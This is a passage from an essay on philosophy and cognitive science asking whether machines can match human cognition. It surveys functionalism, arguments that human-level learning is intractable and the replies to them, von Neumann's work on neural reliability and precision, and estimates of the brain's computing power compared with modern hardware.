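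Different physical states can play the same mental role, which philosophers call multiple realisability. Putnam based a version of functionalism on this idea. Functionalism is the theory that a state counts as a pain or a belief because of what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other mental states. The single state of Turing's three-rule machine is a simple example, because its rules define it completely and an engineer can implement it with a cog or a voltage.

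David Marr, who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave cognitive scientists a way to use this idea. In *Vision* (1982) he separated what problem a system solves, what procedure it follows, and what physical parts carry out that procedure. A cash register solves the problem of addition, and it can do so in decimal or binary, using gears or transistors for either.

The same holds for sorting a list, an example used in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). One procedure for putting 3, 1, 2 in order swaps neighbours that are the wrong way round, giving 1, 3, 2 and then 1, 2, 3. Another takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each in its place among those already sorted. Brains, computers, water pipes or a team of people can carry out either procedure. As van Rooij and colleagues point out, this is difficult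 for psychologists because the same behaviour is compatible with a vast number of procedures and mechanisms. Von Neumann had made nearly the same complaint to Wiener in 1946.

The word "organisation" in the argument is ambiguous. A machine could share our organisation by giving the same responses, by following the same procedures, or by having parts that affect one another as our neurons do. Matching human performance requires only the same responses, or equally good ones. People who want to conclude that the machine would have a mind usually require more than matching responses.

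In a paper he wrote in 1993 and published in 2011, the Australian philosopher David Chalmers argued that a physical system carries out a computation when the pattern of causes and effects among its parts mirrors the structure of the computation. Some properties depend only on that pattern, so they survive any change of parts that preserves it. Chalmers argued that thinking is one of these properties. Digestion isn't, because an artificial stomach that copied the pattern without the chemistry wouldn't break down food.

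Chalmers's definition also answers an objection from Putnam, who had turned against functionalism by 1988. Putnam argued that a rock passes through a long series of physical states, and that someone could label these as the successive states of any program. The rock would then be running every program, and saying that the brain runs one would mean nothing. Chalmers replied that the labels fit only what the rock happened to do. A system that really runs a program would also have gone into the right states if its input had been different, and there is no reason to expect that of a rock.

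Other critics say that a simulated brain need not think, just as a simulated storm gets nobody wet. John Searle's Chinese room is the most famous argument of this type. This objection does not affect a conclusion about performance, because an answer, proof or plan produced by a simulation is still a real one, as are the sums from a simulated calculator.

### From the brain to a computer

If the brain's organisation is a procedure that someone could in principle write down as rules, a general-purpose computer can follow it, because such a computer is universal. The Church–Turing thesis does not guarantee that a computer can do whatever a brain does, although many writers claim that it does. Jack Copeland has spent years correcting this mistake.

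The thesis covers only what a clerk can calculate by following rules. It doesn't limit what other physical things can do, including the clerk's brain. For example, according to standard quantum theory, no rule determines the sequence of clicks from a Geiger counter beside a piece of uranium. This isn't a counterexample to the thesis, because the counter isn't following rules.

In 1985 the Oxford physicist David Deutsch proposed a much stronger principle, that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Ordinary Turing machines can't do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. A quantum computer may solve some problems much faster than an ordinary one, but it can't compute any function that a Turing machine can't.

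Deutsch's principle is a conjecture about nature. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the standard wave equation can lead from a computable starting condition to a later state that no Turing machine can compute. Their starting condition is less smooth than physicists usually assume real waves to be, and nobody has observed such a case. Still, their result shows that familiar equations don't by themselves rule out non-computable processes. The mathematical paper *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) notes that such processes in the brain would not logically require new physics.

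The argument needs more or less of this depending on how we read its first premise. If thinking consists of following definite procedures, the original thesis and universality are enough. If "information processing" means only that the brain somehow uses information, we also have to assume that a computer can imitate the brain processes that matter to cognition, as accurately as cognition requires. This is an assumption about physics, but a far weaker one than Deutsch's. People keep thinking sensibly while their temperature drifts, their neurons fire irregularly and some of their cells die, so human ability is unlikely to depend on the thousandth decimal place of any quantity. If the machine need not be a digital computer, the argument doesn't depend on either thesis.

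### Emulation and evolution

Chalmers also gave an argument that requires no theory of thinking. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), he reasoned that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that a working emulation would be an artificial intelligence. An emulation is a computer model detailed enough to reproduce how the brain's parts affect one another. Its builders would need to know which details of the parts matter, but not which procedures the parts carry out. Chalmers expected artificial intelligence within centuries unless something intervened, such as a disaster or a decision not to build it.

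A weaker argument assumes still less, and even someone who thinks computationalism is completely wrong can accept it. The human brain is a physical thing that evolution produced without foresight, by selecting among random variations. No known law of nature allows such a thing to arise by natural selection but prevents anyone from making one. So some artificial system could have human abilities. But that system might have to consist of living cells, so the argument doesn't show that a digital computer could have those abilities.

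| Starting point | What one has to assume | What could then exist |
|---|---|---|
| Computationalism | Thinking is computation, and its material doesn't matter | A digital computer with the right program |
| Emulation | A computer can imitate the brain's parts closely enough | A computer running a detailed model of a brain |
| Evolution | The brain is a physical thing with a natural origin | Some artificial system, perhaps not a digital one |

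None of these arguments shows when or how a machine with human cognitive ability could be built. Chalmers's estimate of "within centuries" rests on a separate judgement about technology, and evolution took billions of years to produce the intelligence that engineers hope to match in decades. Simon overlooked the difference between principle and practice in 1957, when he announced that machines would handle the full range of human problems "in a visible future". Van Rooij and colleagues quote Fodor's answer to this kind of reasoning, that "possible in principle bakes no bread", and quote Simon as an early example of the error.

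### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, and her co-authors accept computationalism as a tool for building theories, but claim to have proved that nobody can use it to build a human-level machine by training on data. To show this, they imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. Her data contain no errors or bias, she can take as many samples of human behaviour as she has time for, and she can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent. She also knows that a suitable program exists.

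Each sample pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of *n* binary digits, with something a person might do in it. Dr Ingenia must find a program *A* no longer than a limit *K* that usually does slightly better than guessing. If *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B<sub>s</sub>* is the set of those that suit situation *s*, her program has to satisfy

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B<sub>s</sub>*] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

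The fraction is the chance of guessing well, and ε(*n*) is a small margin that may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. Suppose four of 1,024 possible behaviours suit any given situation, so guessing succeeds 0.39 per cent of the time. With *n* = 100 and a margin of 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>, a program that succeeds 0.41 per cent of the time is good enough. Dr Ingenia's method may fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of finding such a program is not negligible.

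Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning and argue that even this low standard is out of reach because the problem is intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of its size. For a problem of size *n* = 100, a method that takes *n*<sup>2</sup> steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps needs about 10<sup>30</sup>.

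Their proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The problem starts with a set of samples, each a string of digits with a label, 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the task is to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, though nobody has proved it.

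Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could run it on the labelled strings and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance in repeated trials, a short rule would exist, and if it never did, there would almost certainly be none. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is supposed to be impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that goes wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks. They also apply the result to single abilities such as language and reasoning.

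Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto found a flaw in the step from human behaviour to labelled strings (*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, 2024). Van Rooij and colleagues use the symbol 𝒟 in two ways. In their description of the problem, 𝒟 is the distribution of what people do in different situations, but in their proof it is any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour might therefore fail completely on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, and then it would be no help in solving that problem. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn *every* distribution that can be sampled efficiently, and computer scientists had accepted a similar claim since the 1980s.

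Guerzhoy supports this by arguing that the proof has absurd consequences. If human behaviour in the proof were replaced with the labelled photographs used to train the Toronto network of 2012, every step would still hold. The proof would then show that no network could learn to sort those photographs, but the Toronto network did. The same reasoning would imply that learning to tell whether a picture is mostly light or mostly dark is intractable.

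Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and speakers mostly follow the grammar of their language. A learning method also has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to find some patterns more readily than others, and the right bias can make a hard problem easy. Repairing the proof would require defining human-like behaviour mathematically and then showing that no bias suits it. One could try to rely on the unusual cases in which people deliberately carry out a secret code, whose results nobody can predict without the key. Guerzhoy replies that we would learn nothing interesting about intelligence from failing to predict these.

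Guerzhoy's reply to the proof succeeds. Children also learn from samples of human behaviour, and they would be just as unable to learn an arbitrary distribution. They manage because human behaviour and their own brains have structure, and the theorem doesn't show that a machine can't exploit such structure. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and van Rooij and colleagues are right that nobody has shown that success is inevitable.

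The claim about decoys is also hard to test. Van Rooij and colleagues write that anyone who finds a system very human-like is not testing it critically enough, so a good result would be taken as a sign that the test was too weak. Matching human ability also doesn't require behaving like a human. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture in 2026 did not have to do what mathematicians typically do, since most of them would have tried to prove the conjecture.

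Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, uses the evolutionary argument to challenge claims of intractability. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either the problems believed to be hard have fast solutions, or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He thinks it more reasonable to doubt the common belief that these problems have no fast solutions. However, creatures who ask this question can only live where such creatures arose, so our existence is weak evidence of how likely that was. Intractability also concerns how a problem's difficulty grows with its size, which the single case of Earth cannot show.

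### Is the brain too complex to model?

Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, and Jobst Landgrebe object to the premise that a machine can have the brain's organisation. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argued that there can be no mathematical model of how people behave in dialogue. They reasoned that a program can only carry out a mathematical model, so no program could converse as people do or have general intelligence.

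In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) now apply their account of complex systems to the whole person. They define a complex system as one that keeps evolving, exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on context and has no fixed set of possible states. They argue that a computer can imitate such a system only partially, as a forecast imitates the weather.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) bases the argument on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one case, followed for long enough, equals the average over all possible cases. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a game multiplies a gambler's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability, so the average gain is 5 per cent per round. But a win and a loss together turn £100 into £90, so a gambler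 who starts with £100 and wins half of 100 rounds ends up with about 52 pence. The average over all possible gamblers is about £13,000, because a very few become enormously rich.

Machine learning relies on the future resembling the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that if people and their surroundings are not ergodic, past data can never represent them adequately, and good results in training don't guarantee good results later. They don't think the flexibility of neural networks helps. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as one likes, but the proof doesn't show that training will find the right network, or that human behaviour is a fixed function.

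Landgrebe and Smith also reply to the argument from physics. They argue that Deutsch's principle is unproven, and that applying it to a brain would require the exact state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> particles and of everything they interact with. Even a perfect simulation, they add, would follow only one possible course of one brain's life. As materialists, they grant that simulation in principle is compatible with their position, but they deny that anyone can ever obtain the necessary models. Although they speak of mathematical impossibility, this is an objection to the practical claim.

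The lack of a guarantee that what a machine has learned will still hold does not show that the machine would fail in practice. People have no such guarantee either, since they also learn from a past that the future may not resemble. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the brain can respond adequately to new situations without preparation. If the brain does this without a complete mathematical model of the world, a machine may not need one either. A machine also does not have to predict what a particular person will do next to be as capable as that person.

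Landgrebe and Smith's account implies that machines will fail on material absent from their training. They point out that many test scores are poor evidence against this prediction, because the questions had leaked into the training data. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI stopped using a popular programming test after finding that its models could reproduce some of the answers. But a disproof of Erdős's conjecture could not have leaked, because none existed yet. Landgrebe and Smith also accept that faulty tests don't establish their thesis.

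### A finding or an assumption?

Van Rooij and colleagues describe computationalism, the view that the mind is a computer, as a foundational assumption of cognitive science. It has led to precise theories, some of which predict people's choices and mistakes well, and this is a reason to take it seriously. But the argument's conclusion that machines could think follows from this assumption, which no experiment has established.

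Researchers still disagree about computationalism. In *Are computational complexity principles relevant for explaining brain activity?* (The Transmitter, 2026), Cristopher Moore of the Santa Fe Institute discusses whether we should think of neural activity as computing at all. Ozkirli (2025) argues in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping* that computational complexity may make it impossible to reduce behaviour to measurements of the brain. If so, computationalism could be true even if nobody could work out the brain's procedures from its activity.

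Van Rooij and Olivia Guest returned to the subject in a 2026 paper on psychologists who use AI systems in place of human thinking. In a Radboud University press release, they warn that research on such models will never be an adequate substitute for understanding human thought. They could be right even if machines become very capable. Guerzhoy expects that if anyone ever builds a system with human-level language, they will do so before anyone can prove that such a system is possible. Such a system would not confirm computationalism, because a machine can match what people do without working the way their brains do.

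## Whether the brain can be matched in hardware

The argument from cognitive science assumes that a machine can have whatever organisation the brain has, but physical differences may prevent this. A digital computer moves between separate states, while the voltages and chemical concentrations in a brain can change by arbitrarily small amounts. If thinking depends on very small differences, a digital machine may lose them. Even if separate states are enough, the brain may have more parts, or more reliable ones, than engineers can build.

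### Continuous brains and digital machines

Turing accepted the facts behind the first doubt. He wrote that a small error about the size of the impulse entering a neuron may make a large difference to the size of the impulse leaving it. A digital model of a particular brain might therefore start out almost exactly right but soon behave quite differently from the original.

Turing replied that the imitation game doesn't require an exact copy. He gave the example of the differential analyser, a continuous machine for solving equations. Some versions typed their answers, and a digital computer couldn't predict exactly what they would type, but it could give the right sort of answer. If the interrogator asked for the value of π (about 3.1416), the computer could choose at random from five values close to it.

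| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

The average of these answers is 3.1406, and they vary as a slightly inaccurate machine's answers would. Turing thought the interrogator would find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart.

The differential analyser is an easy example because engineers know what kinds of errors it makes, but nobody has a table of probabilities for how a person will respond to a request for a sonnet. Turing's reply shows that being continuous doesn't by itself give the brain an advantage in the imitation game, but not how to find a program that gives the right sort of answers.

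A critic can still argue that a continuous quantity holds unlimited detail. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that an idealised neural network can compute things that no Turing machine can, provided its connection strengths are exact real numbers. The infinitely many digits of one such number could contain the answers to infinitely many questions. But real neurons are noisy, and Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen showed that common kinds of random noise remove this advantage, leaving a network that can do no more than a machine with finitely many states.

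In his 1948 lecture, von Neumann had already based his comparison of analogue and digital machines on noise. An analogue machine represents numbers by physical quantities, such as currents or the angles of rotating disks. He pointed out that when such a machine multiplies two numbers, the result is always the product plus a small unknown error. An accuracy of one part in 1,000 was easy to achieve, one in 100,000 was very difficult, and one in a million was impossible with the technology of the time. Digital machines aren't exact either. The product of two 10-digit numbers can have 20 digits, and a machine built for 10 has to drop the rest. But engineers can make this error as small as they like by adding digits, and each extra digit increases the machine's size by a smaller proportion. Going from three digits to four makes the machine a third bigger, while going from ten to eleven makes it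 only a tenth bigger.

This fills a gap in Turing's reply. If noise blurs a quantity in the brain by 1 per cent, a digital machine that records it to four or five places loses nothing that matters. A brain can recover some finer detail by averaging over many cells, but only a finite amount. So continuity is a weak reason to think that a digital machine could not do what a brain does, though it may still be a reason to think that the machine would have to be very large.

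### A mixed system

Von Neumann also doubted that the brain and the computer differ as sharply as the objection assumes. A nerve impulse either happens or doesn't, much like a binary digit, but much else in the body depends on continuous quantities such as the chemistry of the blood. His example was the control of blood pressure, which alternates between digital and analogue processes. A nerve signals the pressure in a series of impulses, and other impulses make muscles contract. The contraction changes the flow of blood, which is continuous, and the new pressure acts on the first nerve again.

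Even a single neuron is partly continuous. A stimulus too weak to set off an impulse still produces a response, which at first is proportional to the stimulus and then follows a more complicated curve. But vacuum tubes and telephone relays are also complicated continuous devices. Von Neumann proposed to call a component all-or-none if it behaves that way under its normal operating conditions. A tube in a computer meets this definition, and he thought it reasonable to assume that a neuron does too. Turing similarly noted that a light switch must pass through positions between on and off, but that we can ignore those positions for most purposes.

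A nerve that signals pressure fires more often when the pressure is higher, perhaps 125 times a second under high pressure and 71 times under a lower one, whereas a computer would represent the pressure in digits. The nerve's code is inefficient, since sending a number of about a million by counting takes a million impulses, while binary needs only about 20. But losing one impulse from the count makes almost no difference, while one wrong binary digit can ruin the result. Von Neumann suspected that the nervous system trades efficiency for safety from error.

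### Neurons and vacuum tubes

Von Neumann then compared the parts of the two systems, using the best figures available in 1948.

| | Neuron | Vacuum tube |
|---|---|---|
| Number in one system | about 10<sup>10</sup> | about 10<sup>4</sup> |
| Volume of each | very small | about a billion times larger |
| Energy use of each | very small | about a billion times greater |
| Highest working rate | about 200 times a second | about a million times a second |
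| Distance across which control takes place | about 0.001 mm (the cell membrane) | about 1 mm (from cathode to grid) |
| Voltage needed for control | tens of millivolts | tens of volts |
| Whole system | about a pound, inside a skull | ENIAC: 30 tons, 150 kilowatts |

A human brain actually weighs about three pounds and uses about 20 watts, and a cell membrane is more than a hundred times thinner than von Neumann supposed. His comparison therefore favored the vacuum tube too much.

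These figures make a tube 5,000 times as fast as a neuron. Von Neumann preferred a ratio of about 2,000, because computers rarely ran their tubes continuously. A tube therefore did somewhat over a thousand times the work of a neuron but used a billion times the space and energy, making it about a million times less efficient. The brain had a million times as many parts as a computer, but each part was 2,000 times slower, so the whole brain could perform only about 500 times as many switching operations per second.

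Von Neumann traced the difference in size between vacuum tubes and neurons to the distance across which each exerts control. A thousandfold difference in that distance becomes a billionfold difference in volume. Engineers couldn't just shrink the tube, because its metal parts sat very close together with only a vacuum between them. A small vibration could bring two parts into contact, and if they were at different voltages, the current could weld them together permanently. An injured cell membrane, by contrast, usually repairs itself after a short delay. Von Neumann concluded that inferior materials were keeping machines from becoming as small and complicated as living things, and he expected the materials to improve. He thought the lack of a theory of automata was a deeper limit.

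Materials did improve, and the transistor avoided the problem with the vacuum. Bell Telephone Laboratories had announced it less than three months before the lecture. A transistor controls current inside a solid, so it has no gap for a vibration to close. Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022 for training neural networks, has 80 billion transistors on about eight square centimetres of silicon. Silicon, like metal, doesn't heal. Engineers made the parts small by making them so reliable that they seldom need repair, without copying the self-repairing tissue that von Neumann admired.

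### Errors and voting

In 1948 reliability was as serious a problem as size. Von Neumann estimated that a person's nerve cells fire about 10<sup>20</sup> times in a lifetime, and he said that the nervous system deals with its own faults throughout without significant outside help. A computer might need 10<sup>12</sup> operations to solve one problem, and a single error could spoil the answer, yet the telephone industry considered a relay excellent if it failed once in 10<sup>9</sup> operations. Engineers therefore designed computers to make every fault conspicuous. They usually traced a fault by dividing the machine in half, finding which half contained it, and dividing again, a method that works well only when there is a single fault.

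Paul Weiss, a biologist in the audience, doubted that any machine could match the brain in this respect. Experimenters can interfere with a nervous system in countless ways that evolution can't have foreseen, and it often still works. He argued that nobody could build in a remedy for each. Von Neumann replied that a designer has to foresee errors only in general terms. A circuit that works as long as no resistor is more than 10 per cent off its proper value will survive anything an experimenter does that keeps the resistors within this limit. Armour plate of a given strength will likewise stop a shell from a gun invented after the plate was made. This answers Weiss's argument as he put it, but a brain that recovers after losing tissue does something more impressive than a circuit that tolerates a bad resistor.

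Von Neumann showed that a simple precaution could make a computer much more reliable. A machine that makes one error in every 10<sup>10</sup> operations will make about 100 errors on a problem that takes 10<sup>12</sup>, so its answer will be useless. He considered connecting three such machines and having them compare results after every operation. If at least two results match, all three machines continue with that result. If all three results differ, the machines stop.

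This arrangement gives a wrong answer only if two machines fail on the same operation. For a particular pair the chance of this is 10<sup>-10</sup> × 10<sup>-10</sup> = 10<sup>-20</sup>. There are three pairs and 10<sup>12</sup> operations, so the chance of a failure anywhere in the problem is

3 × 10<sup>-20</sup> × 10<sup>12</sup> = 3 × 10<sup>-8</sup>,

or about one in 33 million.

The calculation assumes that the machines fail independently. Three copies of a badly designed machine would all make the same mistake, so comparing their results would not reveal it. The calculation also assumes that the device comparing the results never fails. Shannon likened this problem to the old question of who will watch the watchman. If the comparing device also makes one error in 10<sup>10</sup> operations, it will add about 100 errors of its own, and the two extra machines will not have improved reliability.

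### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In his lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, von Neumann (1952) looked for a reliable design in which any part could fail, including the parts that do the checking. His main component was the majority organ, which has three inputs and fires if at least two are active.

He first tried to build voting into the whole network by using three copies of everything at each stage. If each organ fails with probability ε, and each of its three inputs is independently wrong with probability η, the output is wrong with probability

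ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η<sup>2</sup> − 2η<sup>3</sup>).

When ε, the chance that an organ fails, is below one in six, the error can settle at a level not far above ε. For example, organs that fail 8 per cent of the time give a final error of about 10 per cent. A complete network can't always give an organ three independent inputs, and von Neumann's full proof required ε to be below 0.73 per cent. In either case, the method needs far too many parts to be practical. Each additional step in the longest chain of operations triples the number of parts, so a calculation 160 steps deep needs about 3<sup>160</sup>, or 2 × 10<sup>76</sup>, times as many.

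His second scheme, called multiplexing, replaces each wire with a bundle of *N* wires. If at least 93 per cent of them are active, the bundle means "yes". If at most 7 per cent are active, it means "no", and anything in between counts as a malfunction. The failure of a few wires therefore does no harm.

Computing with bundles makes these small errors add up. Suppose three bundles of five wires each enter a set of five majority organs, and each organ takes the same-numbered wire from each bundle. The first two bundles should be fully active, but wire 5 has failed in the first and wire 1 in the second. The third bundle is correctly silent. All five organs should fire, since two of their three inputs should be active, but only organs 2, 3 and 4 receive two active wires. The output therefore has two errors, while the first two bundles had one each.

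Von Neumann therefore followed every computing step with a restoring step. Each wire splits into three, and a fixed set of connections thoroughly scrambles the copies before they enter a new row of majority organs, three to each organ. If a fraction α of the wires in a large bundle is active, the fraction afterwards will be about 3α<sup>2</sup> − 2α<sup>3</sup>. A bundle that is 80 per cent active becomes 90 per cent active, and a second restoring step brings it to 97 per cent. In the same way, 20 per cent falls to 10 and then to 3. The copies must be scrambled because three copies of the same wire would always carry the same signal, so an organ that received all three could not correct an error.

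For his numerical results, von Neumann used a different component, which fires unless both of its inputs are active. The units in Turing's A-type machine work by the same rule. Von Neumann found that if each component fails 1.07 per cent of the time or more, no bundle is large enough to make the system as reliable as one likes. Below that limit, larger bundles reduce the risk of malfunction very quickly. According to his table, with components that fail 0.5 per cent of the time, a bundle of 10,000 wires malfunctions with a probability of 1.6 × 10<sup>-10</sup> per operation. An editor's note gives a recalculated figure of 2.9 × 10<sup>-10</sup>, but the difference hardly matters here.

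The system works even though these components fail once in every 200 operations. But it needs 3*N* components for each original one, where *N* is the number of wires in a bundle. Von Neumann considered a computer with 2,500 tubes that should run for eight hours between errors. He found that it would need bundles of about 14,000 wires, which would bring the total to about 105 million tubes.

Von Neumann thought multiplexing might be less unreasonable for a brain, whose parts are very small and numerous. He supposed that the brain has 10<sup>13</sup> working parts, counting the connections between neurons, that each acts ten times a second, and that a serious error should happen only once in 10,000 years. This required bundles of 20,000 to 30,000. Shannon concluded that something like multiplexing could at least be the basis of the brain's reliability. If so, the brain's 10<sup>13</sup> unreliable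 parts, in bundles of 25,000, do the work of only about 400 million reliable ones.

Von Neumann doubted this comparison. Nerves are bundles of fibres, and some groups of neurons might do the restoring, but he thought his scheme was too rigid and that the nervous system seemed more flexible. In *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, McCulloch recalls that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because they required better neurons than he could expect in real brains. Later measurements support this, at least for the connections between neurons. Many synapses in the cortex fail to pass on more than half of the impulses that reach them, so the brain must get its reliability in some other way. Present computers don't need multiplexing either, since their transistors almost never fail and extra check digits catch most errors in memory. The lectures show that a reliable machine can in principle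 be built from unreliable parts, but engineers solved the practical problem by making better parts.

### Memory, precision and depth

Von Neumann took up the comparison again in *The Computer and the Brain*, the book that Yale University Press made in 1958 from his unfinished Silliman lectures. *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) remarks that scientists in the 1940s probably knew more about the anatomy of the brain than about advanced digital computing, and that this has since reversed. His estimate of the brain's memory shows how little he had to go on. He assumed that

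- each of 10<sup>10</sup> neurons receives about 14 separate yes-or-no impressions a second,
- a life lasts about 60 years, or 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds,
- the brain never truly forgets anything.

The result is 14 × 10<sup>10</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> = 2.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> binary digits, or 35 million terabytes.

Turing had quoted estimates of between 10<sup>10</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> digits in 1950 and inclined towards the lower ones. He thought most of this capacity probably held visual impressions, which is partly why 10<sup>9</sup> digits seemed enough to him for the imitation game. Von Neumann's figure is almost 300,000 times the highest of these estimates and 28 billion times the lowest.

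Turing was probably much nearer the truth than von Neumann, who calculated how much information the brain could receive and assumed that it kept all of it. People forget a great deal, and most neurons receive signals from other neurons rather than new information from the outside world. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory experiments that people retain only about two binary digits a second, or about 10<sup>9</sup> over a lifetime. This measures what people can show they remember, and the brain may use far more storage to hold it. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues found that synapses in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, come in about 26 distinguishable sizes. A synapse of this kind could store about 4.7 binary digits, so 10<sup>14</sup> of them could store about 5 × 10<sup>14</sup>, or some 60 terabytes, which would fit on a few ordinary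 disk drives.

The book's more lasting idea is about precision. Karl Lashley, a psychologist at the 1948 meeting, had complained that von Neumann made too much of it, since living things are never precise. A person can estimate the number of books on a shelf at a glance, with some error, but needs much longer to count them. Von Neumann agreed that the final answer often needs little precision, but a computer needs much more in the intermediate steps because its calculations are so long. Suppose a problem takes 100 million multiplications, each with a small rounding error. The errors partly cancel, so the total is likely to be about 10,000 times a single error (the square root of 100 million). For an answer good to 10 per cent, each step must be accurate to one part in 100,000. Later steps also magnify earlier errors, so in practice the machine needs eight to ten decimal places.

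Nerves that signal by their rate of firing can hardly be precise to more than two or three decimal places. With three places, a long calculation could end in an error ten times as large as the quantity it was meant to find. Von Neumann concluded that the brain can't work through long chains of arithmetic as a computer does. It must do many things at once and only a few in succession, so its calculations have little of what he called logical and arithmetical depth. Language Log's *Brain Wars* notes that Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early learning network called the perceptron, also argued that the brain can't take very many steps. People can recognise a picture in about half a second, and if a neuron needs about five thousandths of a second to recover, there is time for only about a hundred successive steps.

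The brain's low precision and little depth make it easier for a digital machine to match. A fast processor can carry out in sequence the operations that many slow neurons carry out at once, and it doesn't need many digits for any of them. Engineers have since found that artificial neural networks also work well at low precision. They often train them in bfloat16, a 16-bit format accurate to between two and three decimal digits, which is about the precision von Neumann estimated for the nervous system. But his argument doesn't cover everything people do, since someone who spends an afternoon on a proof takes many steps in succession, often with the help of written symbols.

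### Brains and computers now

In 2009 Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues dissolved tissue from the brains of four men into a uniform soup, counted the cell nuclei in samples of it, and found an average of about 86 billion neurons per brain. This is nearly nine times the figure von Neumann used, though four brains are a small sample. About 69 billion of the neurons are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement, and only 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex. Estimates of the number of synapses usually lie between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup>.

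The amount of computing these cells do is harder to estimate. Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the question in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. One of his methods starts by counting the impulses that synapses receive. If each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 impulse a second on average, the total is 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> impulses a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 arithmetic operations to reproduce the effect of each impulse, it has to perform 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second.

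Carlsmith checked this against other methods. One takes the computing that engineers need to imitate part of the nervous system, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. Another uses the physics of heat. Erasing one binary digit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can't erase more than about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> digits a second. He concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would more likely than not be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He put the chance that a machine would need more than 10<sup>21</sup> at less than 10 per cent.

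Some neuroscientists think counting impulses leaves out much of what a neuron does. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem trained artificial networks to predict when a detailed computer model of a single cortical neuron would fire. They needed a network with five to eight layers. If every neuron requires a network like this, the computing needed to match the whole brain is far above the middle of Carlsmith's range. However, reproducing every response of a cell may take much more computing than performing the cell's function.

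In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to forecasts that use the brain's computing power to predict when human-level machines will arrive. He argued that an artificial system would probably work by different methods, so the brain's requirements are a poor guide to what it would need. A machine might need much less computing than a brain, or much more if its methods are poor. The brain does show that at least one method can achieve human-level cognition on 20 watts.

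Today's machines cover most of Carlsmith's range. One H100 chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at 16-bit precision, the amount he thought was probably enough, while using up to 700 watts. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, led the November 2025 ranking of the world's fastest with about 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second at much higher precision. The largest AI data centres of 2026 have hundreds of thousands of chips at least as fast as the H100. Half a million H100s could in theory perform 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, half the amount Carlsmith thought would very likely be enough.

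These are peak rates, and few programs come close to them. A chip keeps most of its data in separate memory and often has to wait for it, while a brain stores much of what it knows in the same synapses it uses to compute. A machine could therefore match the brain in arithmetic and still fall short in moving data. Even so, a lack of raw computing power is no longer a good reason to think that people can't build a human-level machine, and the brain's advantage is now mainly that it uses less energy.

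### Mapping and emulating brains

To emulate a brain, engineers would need to know how its parts connect and how each one behaves. The first complete wiring diagram was of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimetre long. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published it in 1986, after spending more than a decade tracing the worm's 302 neurons through thousands of electron microscope pictures.

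Forty years later nobody has an emulation that does everything the worm does, even though a cheap laptop has more than enough power to run one. The wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but gives little indication of how strongly they affect one another. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded. The responses often differed from what the wiring suggested, partly because some signals travel as chemicals released outside the synapses.

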